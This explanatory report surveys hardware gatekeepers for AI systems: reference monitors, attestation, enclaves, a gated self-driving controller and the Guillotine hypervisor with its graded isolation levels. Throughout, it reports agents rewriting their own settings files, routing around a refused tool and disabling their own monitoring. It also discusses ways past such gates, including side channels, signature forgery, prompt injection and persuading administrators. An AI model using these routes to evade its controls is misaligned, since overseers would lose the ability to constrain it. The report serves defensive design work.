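# Hardware-enforced gatekeepers for AI systems: how they would work and how much of the AI ecosystem they could cover

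## What is a hardware gatekeeper, and why put it in hardware?

A hardware gatekeeper is a checkpoint between an AI system and the things that system can affect. Every action the AI proposes goes through the gatekeeper, which allows, changes or blocks it. The gatekeeper sits in a physical device so that the AI cannot switch it off or get around it. In the more ambitious designs, the people running the AI cannot remove it either. As of late 2026, such gatekeepers exist as papers and small prototypes. Most of the ideas behind them come from computer security and are decades older than today's AI.

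AI agents create the need for a gatekeeper. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, a language model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. These commands can edit files, start programs and fetch web pages, and with the right connections they can move money or turn a motor. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with operating systems, the software that normally controls what programs on a computer may do. Of 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in the agents, and most of the missing ones were protections. By default, the model's commands run with all the permissions of the person using the computer.

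Suppose an agent runs a pump in a chemical plant, and the pressure must never exceed six bar. A simple way to enforce the limit is a filter, a short program on the agent's own computer that checks each command and rejects any that would set the pressure above six bar. But the filter is a file on that computer, so an agent with permission to edit files may be able to change it. A hardware gatekeeper would instead be a small box with its own processor and memory, placed on the only cable to the pump. It would block the same commands, but the agent couldn't rewrite the box's memory by sending it commands, because the box has no function for doing so.

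The weakness of the first arrangement has shown up in practice. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in the most permissive mode each one wrote to its own settings file in all five runs. The tests did not show that the agents then ran under the new settings. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents weakening safety monitoring that they could reach (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

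A monitor also differs from a gate in its timing. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The system can stop a conversation, but by then the agent may have completed the action, which stopping does not undo. A gate holds the action back until the check is over. This delays every action, including the harmless ones.

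### The reference monitor

The standard for judging a gate of this kind is the reference monitor, an expert panel's proposal set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted single computers to serve many users at once, some with clearance for secret material and some without. The danger was that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to seize control of the machine. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permissions in the cells. In the pump example, the agent's row would hold "read" under the pressure gauge and "set, up to six bar" under the pump.

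Anderson attached three requirements:

1. The mechanism must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought the reason obvious: a check that someone can alter protects nothing.
3. The mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and nobody has grounds for certifying it.

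The third requirement addresses a problem that still troubles AI safety testing. Organisations in 1972 already hired "tiger teams" to break into their systems, and Anderson knew of no team that had failed. But he argued that even a failed break-in would leave the system's security unknown, since the outcome depends on who is on the team.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not pass as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system also failed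 the tampering requirement, since several teams had already broken into it.

Li and colleagues found that rules in the model's prompt, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder, fail all three requirements. The model may not follow them, text from a web page can override them because it reaches the model through the same input, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with them. A check outside the model can do better, but only for actions that pass through it. In one of their tests, an agent's file-writing tool was set to refuse writes outside the permitted folder. The agent wrote the file through a different tool in all five runs, in four of them after a refusal. Using a second AI model as the checker raises another difficulty, because that model has to read text the first one wrote.

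Mathematical proofs about gates depend on the same condition. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a software gate for agents, proves that if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate's release, then every run obeys the gate's four rules. According to the paper, the proof work exposed two real bugs in the code, so it was useful even if the theorem sounds like a tautology. But the theorem doesn't show that every such operation does wait. A tool that searches the agent's code for paths around the gate helps against accidental bypass, which is all the paper claims for it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states most plainly that the gate's control is complete only if the agent has no other way to act.

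Hardware makes these requirements easier to meet. A program that searches other programs for stray paths will miss some, whereas someone who builds a plant can count the cables. If only one cable leads to the pump and the box sits on it, an inspector can confirm that the box is "always invoked" by checking the wiring. Separate memory goes a long way towards making the box "tamper-proof", and a device with one job can be small. Anderson also defined the mechanism as a combination of hardware and software, and expected general-purpose computers to need hardware for the checks. But using hardware doesn't guarantee any of these properties. The box still runs code that somebody wrote and may have got wrong, and a gate on the pump's cable does nothing about the agent's internet connection.

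*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that a reference monitor determines where enforcement has to sit, but not which policy it enforces. If an engineer enters a limit of sixty bar instead of six, a gate that meets all three of Anderson's requirements will still pass a command for fifty.

### The parts that already exist

Ordinary computers and servers already contain several mechanisms for controlling or proving what software they run, and most proposals for hardware gatekeepers combine them.

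The most basic is the digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that signer and matches the file. For example, Microsoft signs the boot loader, the program that starts Windows, and each PC holds a certificate containing the public key for the check. If even one character of the boot loader changes, the signature no longer matches. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the original certificate dates from 2011, with an expiry date of 19 October 2026, and a 2023 certificate replaces it. A signature cannot show that the signer was right to approve the file.

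Secure boot checks signatures when a computer starts. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the procedure. Before a piece of startup software runs, the computer's built-in software compares it with a list of forbidden signers and files and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the computer checks a list of approved signers and files, and blocks anything on neither list. This stops a malicious startup program that nobody on the approved list has signed. The forbidden list exists because vendors sometimes discover a flaw in a program after signing it. Secure boot acts only locally and cannot by itself prove to an outsider that it is on.

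For that, a computer needs somewhere safe to keep records. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and "measurements", which are short fingerprints of the startup software and settings. A disk-encryption program can use the TPM to keep a laptop's disk locked if those measurements have changed unexpectedly. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the specification, stresses that a TPM cannot control which software runs on a PC. Other programs have to set a policy and act on it, so a TPM alone is not a gatekeeper by Anderson's standard.

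Attestation lets a distant party check what software a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. One machine produces signed evidence about its own software, a verifier compares that evidence with the expected values, and a third party uses the result to decide how to treat the machine. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse to transact with a system that fails the comparison. The evidence builds up in layers as the machine starts. Code in read-only memory measures the boot loader before running it, and the boot loader then measures the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the bottom layer, a piece of hardware called the root of trust. All the later checks assume that this hardware is correct, and the distant party typically has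 to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is.

The last part is the trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working demonstration built by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security. The owner of a valuable AI model leases it to a borrower it does not trust, who runs the model on the borrower's own machine. The enclave keeps the model's parameters hidden, reports how much computing the borrower does, and contains an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The developers said the demonstration was not ready for use, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for this work, and still needed countermeasures against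 certain hardware attacks.

### Two places to put a gate

The box on the pump's cable and the off-switch in the enclave are both gates, but they control different things.

An action-level gate sits between an AI and whatever the AI acts on, such as a motor, a network or a bank account. It receives the AI's commands, and perhaps sensor readings, so it can apply rules about content, such as a limit of six bar or a thousand dollars. It receives no information about why the model issued a command, and it doesn't need to identify the model. Some designs check the sender instead of the content. Birkholz and colleagues describe dangerous equipment, in a power grid or a chemical plant, that accepts commands only from devices whose attestation satisfies a policy. That keeps out a compromised controller, but on its own it would let an approved controller send a foolish command. Guillotine, a proposed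 design, puts the boundary around the whole computer that runs the model.

A chip-level gate sits in or around an AI chip, a processor used to train and run large models, and controls whether the chip may run a given computation. It receives information such as the signature on a model file, the identity of the software, the amount of computing done so far, or whether a licence is still valid. It receives little information about the computation's consequences. For example, the Future of Life Institute's enclave could count the borrower's uses of the model and cut off access, but none of its three guarantees concerned what the borrower asked or what the model answered.

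An action-level gate protects only one pump, whichever AI controls it. A chip-level gate would work wherever its chip is installed. This difference has led to interest in combining the two, using chips that run a model only when an action-level gatekeeper is present.

### Secure against whom?

Three adversaries matter here, and they differ mainly in what they can get their hands on.

The AI can act only through its outputs. It can send commands, write programs, probe for flaws in any software that reads its messages, and try to persuade people to help it, but it cannot physically tamper with the equipment. A simple box on a cable is therefore a strong defence against it, provided the code that reads the commands is sound and nobody agrees to rewire the pump.

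The owner of a machine can open the gatekeeper's box or run a second cable past it. Much existing security hardware is not designed to resist the owner. The NSA describes the aim of secure boot as restricting startup software to what the system's owner trusts, and the owner can add to the approved list. Enclaves are the exception. Birkholz and colleagues give the case of a manufacturer hiding an AI model from attackers who may include its own customer. Anderson's principles offer little help here because he left out physical security, assuming it was already provided. Designers who worry about owners therefore add cases that are tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter, or tamper-evident, meaning that alteration leaves visible or measurable signs, though these help only if someone checks for them.

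A state can do everything an owner can, with better laboratories. It can also order a manufacturer to hand over signing keys, have a weakness built into a chip at the factory, or make its own chips with no gate in them. Anderson warned of a similar weakness, "trap doors", which are hidden entrances that a system's builders might leave behind. His remedy was to have people with full security clearance write the critical parts in a secure environment. That suits a state protecting its own computers, but it doesn't show whom two rival states would both trust to build the gate.

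So a gate's strength depends on who is trying to get past it. The pump's box may stop a very capable AI, yet a technician may be able to bypass it with a spare length of cable. The enclave offers real but imperfect protection against a borrower who controls the whole machine, but it barely constrains the model inside, whose answers leave unchecked until someone uses the off-switch. A licence check on a chip could stop an ordinary buyer but not a government with its own chip factory.

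How much hardware gatekeepers could contribute to AI safety depends on three questions. The first is whether engineers can build a gate that cannot be bypassed and whose rules catch harmful actions. The second is whether AI systems that train and work behind a gate stay within its limits or learn to look for ways past it. The third is who would still run capable models on machines without a gate.

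## How would a gate between an AI and the machinery it controls work?

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed design for an action-level gate, with a self-driving car as their main example. The gate has to cope with an AI that makes mistakes, one that an outsider has manipulated, and one that attacks the gate itself. As a worst case, they assume the attacking AI is trying to cause a catastrophe and knows the full design and source code of everything around it. The gate decides without waiting for a person, because people need at least a tenth of a second to react, and a processor can execute hundreds of millions of instructions in that time.

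### From the AI to the steering

The car has two computers. One runs the AI. The other, the controller, sits between the AI and the car's sensors (such as cameras and radar) and actuators (the devices that steer, accelerate and brake). A program on the controller, the rule enforcement module, does the checking, and only this program may read the sensors or command the actuators.

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, and one of the rules limits how sharply it may turn at each speed.

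1. The controller passes the sensor readings to the AI.
2. The AI replies with a command to steer 30 degrees to the left.
3. The module takes the car's speed from the sensors and works out the largest permitted angle, say 4 degrees. The AI can't mislead it about the speed, because the module doesn't get that figure from the AI.
4. Since 30 is more than 4, the module changes the command to 4 degrees and sends that to the steering.

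A command for 3 degrees would have passed unchanged. For other violations, the rules can require the module to send nothing to the actuators. The module can also return an error so that the AI tries again.

An AI could cause a crash by staying silent while the car heads for a wall. Wang and colleagues deal with this by treating silence as a command to do nothing, which the rules can replace like any other command. The rules therefore need to turn "do nothing" into "brake" when an obstacle is close, and they must not simply reject a command where inaction could do harm. Replacing a command can also be dangerous, because if the AI swerves hard to miss a pedestrian, the gate would substitute the gentler turn and the car might hit the pedestrian.

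### Writing, signing and changing the rules

The design separates the module's code from its rules. Engineers write the code, and subject specialists, such as traffic experts, draft the rules in a restricted language close to ordinary English. A public body approves the rules. An interpreter inside the module then translates them into a form the computer can execute.

The rule language bans recursion, where a rule refers back to itself, and anything probabilistic, so each rule reduces to something simple, such as a decision tree, and software can check every path through it. These limits are meant to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole mechanism. The interpreter has to pass the same scrutiny, because officials approve the readable text but the car follows the interpreter's translation.

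An attacker who could swap the rules file would have no need to defeat the module, so the module accepts only signed rules:

1. An official plugs a USB key into a signing terminal, a computer that stays offline, and can stay switched off between signings. A chip in the USB key holds the secret signing key and never releases it.
2. The terminal computes a hash of the rules file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and sends the hash to the chip.
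3. The chip signs the hash and returns the signature.
4. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the car. The channel needn't be secure, because the next step would reveal any change.
5. The module computes the hash for itself and checks the signature with a public key built into its code. It also checks the version number. If everything matches, it loads the rules.

The version number matters because old rules remain validly signed. Without a version check, an attacker could reinstall last year's rules to bring back a looser limit. The terminal needs protection because the chip signs whatever hash it receives. A compromised terminal could show one file to the official and send the chip the hash of another.

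A second terminal, with a different key, signs the module's own code. The controller's Trusted Platform Module anchors the checks at start-up, and the controller does not run a module with an invalid signature.

To avoid giving one person control of the rules, Wang and colleagues suggest M-of-N signatures, where the module accepts a change only after any M of the N authorised signers have signed it. If a car's rules need three signatures out of five, a thief must obtain three keys, and two absent signers can't hold up an urgent correction. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but a single signer could then block every update. Wang and colleagues describe this scheme for the rules, but the key that signs the module deserves at least as much protection, because its holder can approve a module that ignores the rules.

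### The proof and its assumptions

The security argument depends on three assumptions:

- The AI and the machinery run on separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks. This excludes an owner who opens the controller, and also an AI that directs a robot to solder a wire past it.
- People can write rules that, if enforced, prevent the foreseeable harms. The rules need to cover only present and near-future risks, since people can update them.

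Given these, Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that the module will send out only acceptable commands. Write $c$ for the AI's command, $s$ for the state of the car, and $\text{rectify}(c, r, s)$ for the command that results from applying rules $r$. The assumption about rules then becomes:

$$\exists\, q \;\; \forall c, s: \quad \text{rectify}(c, q, s) \in \text{Acceptable}(s)$$

In words, there is a set of rules $q$ such that, whatever the AI commands and whatever the car is doing, the corrected command is acceptable. Another premise is that the engineers' module, $\text{REM}$, applies rules correctly:

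$$\text{REM}(c, r, s) = \text{rectify}(c, r, s)$$

It remains to show that the car is running this module with these rules, and the cryptography does that work. The proof takes it that each public key has exactly one matching secret key, that checking a signature with the matching public key gives back the signed value, and that two files have the same hash only if they are identical. Before loading a module $m$, the controller makes this comparison, where $k$ is the secret key used for signing:

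$$\text{verify}(\text{sign}(\text{hash}(\text{REM}), k), \text{pub}) = \text{hash}(m)$$

If the two sides agree, the hashes are equal, so $m$ is the engineers' module. The same reasoning shows that the loaded rules $r$ are the approved rules $q$. Putting the pieces together gives:

$$m(c, r, s) = \text{rectify}(c, q, s) \in \text{Acceptable}(s)$$

The last three steps of the published proof cite the wrong premises, and one of them cites itself. A reader can correct these citations from the earlier steps, and the conclusion does follow. The harder problem is that the proof assumes both that the module applies the rules correctly and that the rules are adequate. It proves only that the car has loaded the files that people signed.

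Wang and colleagues expect testing and formal verification to show that the module is correct. This is realistic for a rule like the steering limit, because the module's decision logic takes a limited range of inputs and keeps no hidden memory. But they also suggest building the module on rule engines such as Drools or Prolog. These are general-purpose systems, far larger than a steering limit requires, and Prolog programs normally rely on recursion, which the rule language forbids.

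A signature check at loading also can't show that a program is safe while it runs, because a signed file can contain flaws. Suppose the code that reads incoming messages has a bug that lets a sender alter the module's working memory with an unusual message. The file on disk stays the same and its signature remains valid, but the running program no longer does what the engineers wrote. The AI in this design sends messages to the controller all day, so it has many chances to find such a flaw.

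The greatest risk is in the software beneath the module. The prototype's controller runs Linux, whose core has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system that Anderson judged too large to analyse. Wang and colleagues argue that trusted computing keeps the operating system from being compromised, but the mechanisms they cite check software as it starts or loads. Even careful security code contains mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found exploitable programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the kind of software that would check the gate's signatures. A stricter version of the design would run the module on a simple processor with no general operating system and accept only short messages in a fixed format.

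The formulas also leave out the actuators. They describe what the module sends, but not whether the steering might receive commands from elsewhere. The proof for the software gate in *Stop Means Stop* had the same limit. In the car, the wiring and the software that guards the controller's ports have to keep such commands from reaching the steering.

The proof assumes that two files never share a hash, which is false. SHA-256, the hash function in the prototype, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, so there are more possible files than hashes and some files must share one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a negligible probability of this happening by chance, but an attacker would search for a match deliberately. By known methods, finding a file that matches one particular rules file takes around $2^{256}$ attempts. Finding any two files that match each other takes around $2^{128}$, and this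 lower figure applies if the AI helps to draft the rules, since it could prepare a harmless version for signing and a harmful one with the same hash. Neither search is feasible. The proof still holds if it assumes only that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, but it then depends on what attackers know how to compute.

### What the prototype tested

Wang and colleagues built a small prototype and tested it in three ways.

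In the driving test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, planned a route across a square map with passable and impassable cells. The researchers tested ten random maps of each size ten times. When the model tried to move off the road, the module blocked the move and reported the violation back to it, and the model planned again until it produced a permitted step.

| Map size | Success, model alone | Success, model with module |
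|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

The module kept the model on the road and also helped it reach the destination. A correct filter on a fully known map will always keep the model on the road, so perfect compliance shows only that the code worked. But a filter can't make a model go anywhere. The improvement in reaching the destination came from the error messages and the repeated attempts, and the test didn't separate their effects.

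The map also stood still while the model tried again. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, so on a road the module would often have to choose a safe substitute itself. The test covered neither this nor a model that was trying to cause harm. The test shows that the loop of command, check and correction can work for one simple rule. Even a hundred successes in a hundred independent runs would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, which would be intolerable in a car.

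In the second test, the researchers tampered with the software. Linux blocked the module from running when its file had been altered, and blocked the rules file from being opened when that had been altered. It recorded both attempts in the system log. This confirms that the loading checks work as designed, but the test did not cover flaws in correctly signed software.

In the third test, a process standing in for a malicious AI tried to open the port that leads to the actuators, and a small program in the core of the Linux operating system blocked it. The program refuses every process except the module. Because this barrier is software, an attacker who gained control of the operating system's core could remove it. In the full design, the AI runs on a separate computer and can reach the steering only through the controller, so it would have to break into the controller before the software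 barrier mattered. The wiring therefore provides the main protection, but only as long as the controller's own software is not compromised.

### Does the cryptography hold against any intelligence?

Wang and colleagues make the ambitious claim that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better against the design's cryptography than try every key, provided that the mathematical assumptions hold and nobody leaks a key. A 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values. If each of the world's 8 billion people ran a 128-core processor that tested one key per core per clock cycle, the search would take about $6 \times 10^{47}$ years.

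This calculation doesn't apply to the signatures in the design, because a public key is mathematically related to its secret key, and an attacker can try to exploit that relationship instead of guessing keys one by one. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the type behind the Ed25519 signatures that Wang and colleagues mention, the best general method known before 2026 takes about $2^{128}$ steps, which is still far too many to be practical. But nobody has proved that a much faster method can't exist, and an infinitely intelligent AI would find one if it did. The threat model therefore assumes an AI that has every ability except discovering new mathematics.

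The formal proof doesn't fill the gap, because none of its premises rules out computing the secret key from the public key. The AI knows the full design, so it has the public key. If it could compute the secret key, it could sign its own rules, and the USB chip and the offline terminal wouldn't prevent this. M-of-N signatures would help little, because the AI would only have to repeat the computation M times.

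AI systems have now made discoveries of roughly this sort. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed about 60 hours, roughly $100,000 of computing and occasional guidance from one researcher. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, and the method doesn't carry over to other schemes, so the attack doesn't affect the signatures in the car. But it shows that two years of expert scrutiny is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

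A factoring record set on 3 September 2026 is less of a threat to the design. RSA signatures rely on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Eric Lu set the record by factoring an 862-bit challenge number, and *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, meaning about $2^{74}$ steps to break it. Wang and colleagues name 3,072-bit RSA, which experts usually rate at about 128 bits, so breaking it by known methods would take something like $10^{16}$ times as much work. A gate with an old 1,024-bit key would be much more vulnerable, because such a key is usually rated at about 80 bits and would take only some 64 times as much work to break as the number Lu factored.

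A more serious but less clear problem emerged in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the problem does not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods.

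The best clue to which algorithms are affected is an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued on 2 December. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from it that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory tells operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes Ed25519 and the widely used P-256 curve. RSA is not on the list, and the advisory accepts 3,072-bit RSA and the larger P-384 curve as temporary substitutes. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers can call an algorithm broken even when the attack is too slow to carry out.

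On a more cautious reading, the list could partly restate old policy. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that the agency had not approved any of them for its most sensitive systems anyway. Experts also disagree about RSA. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing on the findings and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), takes the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

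For the algorithms in the Governable AI design, and one likely replacement, the position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Algorithm | Place in the design | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Suggested for signatures | Probably weakened, on Valsorda's inference; no public confirmation |
| ECDSA | Suggested for signatures | Same doubt with the P-256 curve; P-384 acceptable as a stopgap |
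| RSA-3072 | Suggested for signatures | Far beyond the factoring record; acceptable as a stopgap, though Prince advises caution |
| SHA-256 | Hash function in the prototype | No published attack among these results |
| ML-DSA | None; a post-quantum replacement | Unaffected by the December findings, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

A designer starting now has good reason to avoid 256-bit curves. According to Stern (2026), the National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms pairs the strongest version of ML-DSA with the longer hashes SHA-384 or SHA-512. But ML-DSA also rests on an unproved assumption, about problems in structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical result on these lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the result and remains confident in its standards, while Anthropic wrote that the work lowers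 its long-term confidence in structured lattices (quoted in Matishak and Martin).

Requiring two signatures of unrelated types on every rules file and every module would reduce dependence on any single assumption. Lattice-based ML-DSA could be paired with one of the hash-based schemes in the NIST standard SP 800-208, which NSA (2024) approves for all classification levels. The security of these schemes depends only on the hash function. An AI would then need breakthroughs against both lattices and hashing to forge an update.

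The gate must also be able to change its cryptographic algorithms after installation, because cars and industrial plants stay in use for decades. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability as the real measure of readiness. A new module can supply a new public key and a new way of checking signatures, but the car will accept the module only if it carries a valid signature under the old scheme. The replacement therefore has to arrive before anyone can forge such signatures. If the controller's lowest-level key is in read-only memory, a software update can't replace it, and the owner will need a new chip.

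## How would a gate around the computer that runs the model work?

The gate in the car checks commands to the steering but not the AI's other connections. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a gate around the whole computer that runs the model, so that the gate covers every message in or out. Their design adapts the hypervisor, the program that cloud companies use to run several customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. They assume the adversary is a finished, deployed model that may escape by accident or on purpose, and that may study the machine confining it to find a weakness. *Guillotine* is a workshop paper and includes no prototype or measurements.

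### Separate cores for the model and its supervisor

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor and the customers' programs use the same processor cores. Permissions stop a customer's program from reading the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor leaves traces in shared hardware such as the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. A program can time its own memory accesses and work out from the slow ones what the hypervisor has been doing. An AI could use this kind of leak, called a side channel, to learn how its gate works.

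Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor different cores, each with their own memory and caches. No wire runs from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. In the other direction, private wires let a hypervisor core do the following:

- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off
- read and change the memory of a paused core
- wipe the caches, where a model might hide information
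- fix which parts of memory hold executable code, so that the model can't add new code or alter the old

Mickens and colleagues intend the lock on executable code to keep a model from rewriting itself, but a model with access to a Python interpreter could still write new scripts and run them. The processor treats a Python script as data read by a program that is already loaded, so the lock doesn't cover it.

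### One request, out and back

The model cores have no direct connection to a network card, a disk or a GPU. They reach each device through a port, a permission the hypervisor grants for that one device. For example, a model would need a port for the network card to look up a compound in an online chemistry database.

1. The model writes its request into a strip of memory that it shares with the hypervisor. It then writes to the port's address in that strip, which sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core stop and look.
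2. The hypervisor core reads the request and can log it. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor continues.
3. The hypervisor contacts the database itself over an encrypted connection. Its certificate identifies it as a Guillotine machine, so the database can treat the connection with suspicion. Guillotine machines refuse connections from each other, which keeps confined models from working together to improve themselves.
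4. The reply arrives at the hypervisor, which can read and alter it.
5. The hypervisor puts the reply in the shared strip and interrupts the model core, which picks it up.

The hardware limits how many interrupts reach the hypervisor, to guard against a model flooding it. The design also forbids giving a guest system direct use of a network card, a common shortcut that would let some exchanges bypass the hypervisor.

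The model can still measure how long replies take. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no isolation layer can both behave exactly like bare hardware and add no delay, so a model may be able to tell that it is behind a gate. Detecting the gate wouldn't by itself defeat Guillotine, which aims to hide the gate's details rather than its existence.

### A supervisor small enough to prove correct

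Guillotine's hypervisor doesn't have to share its cores with the model or imitate hardware for it, so it can be much simpler than a commercial one. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to verify it formally, by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. If the hypervisor still fails one of its own checks while running, the machine goes offline.

One of their examples is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Computer-checked proofs show that its code matches its specification and that a program can change or read only what its permissions allow (Alhindi 2026, *Taming AI Agents with seL4*). According to seL4's developers, the proofs also rule out buffer overflows, a common type of bug that could let a message take over the car's controller.

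The proofs assume that the hardware and the start-up code are correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the proofs don't cover timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* says work on that problem is still under way. Guillotine's separate cores would complement seL4 by removing many of these channels in hardware.

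Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel doesn't make a verified system. Guillotine's hypervisor would also need encryption software and drivers for its network cards, disks and GPUs, and a flaw in any of these could open the gate. Alhindi built a team of five AI agents on seL4, with each agent and tool in its own isolated compartment. Of the 22 compartments, 11 held drivers and network software, and the security argument depends on trusting the drivers.

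Alhindi also tested what such a kernel can enforce, using 249 cases in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that an agent reads. When the agent had permission to use every function, 48% of the attacks succeeded. When it had only the functions its task required, 7% succeeded. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The script succeeded in 248 cases with full permissions, and the kernel blocked 181 of those when permissions were restricted. The other 67 attacks used functions that the task required. For example, an agent with permission to pay a bill can pay the attacker instead.

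These figures are close to a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. Someone who had to set them before knowing the task would probably allow more. The prototype also ran a debug version of seL4 on an emulated processor, a setup the proofs don't cover.

Engineers can also verify the program that carries out the model's commands. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that whatever action the model chooses, the framework releases only the effects that its policy permits. The proof doesn't cover the operating system or the hardware, and it assumes that the agent can't bypass the framework. A Guillotine machine could help justify that assumption, because everything the model sends has to go through a port.

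### Disconnection and the seven administrators

If the model defeats the software or the chips, Guillotine falls back on physical switches. Administrators work from a control console with private wires to the hypervisor cores. Before loading a model, the console uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and the right hypervisor. From then on the system is at one of six isolation levels:

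1. **Standard:** the model uses its ports under the ordinary checks.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of them.
3. **Severed:** the model can't use any port, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** the switches damage the cables, and someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
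6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores and the equipment around them.

Level 3 is useful for an investigation because it preserves the working memory, which cutting the power would erase. Even level 6 affects only one site, so a copy of the model elsewhere would survive.

The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange a regular signal called a heartbeat. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes offline. A model that crashed the hypervisor or cut off the console would take itself offline. But a heartbeat shows only that the sender is running, and a hypervisor under the model's control could keep sending it.

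The hypervisor can move the system to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Tightening the level takes the votes of three of the seven administrators, and loosening it takes five. Any three worried administrators can therefore restrict the model and keep it restricted, since the other four are one vote short of reversing the decision. A model trying to deceive the administrators would have to win over five of them, whether to loosen its confinement or to block a tightening. If both decisions took a simple majority, four would be enough for either.

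However, any three administrators, honest or not, can also shut down a service that people depend on. Mickens and colleagues set no higher threshold for the irreversible levels, so three votes would be enough to destroy a data centre. A malicious model or a saboteur might try to bring this about. Requiring more votes for levels 5 and 6 would reduce this risk while still letting three people take the system offline in an emergency. The arithmetic also depends on the administrators deciding independently, but an argument that persuades one may persuade the others.

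### What the design leaves open

The largest gap is in the second step of the network request, where the hypervisor decides whether the request is reasonable. Guillotine relies on a misbehaviour detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. They suggest several ways to build it, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs or altering the model's internal activity while it computes an answer. The detector belongs to the trusted part of the system, so the gate can be no more reliable than the detector. If the detector is itself a neural network, it fails Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism. A proof about the hypervisor would then guarantee that the machine carries out the detector's decisions, but nobody could verify that those decisions are correct.

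The special chips that Guillotine needs don't exist either. Mickens and colleagues write that the isolation they want needs a different kind of hardware support. *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents a software gate for agents, misreads Guillotine as a design for ordinary processors, with custom chips as a later step.

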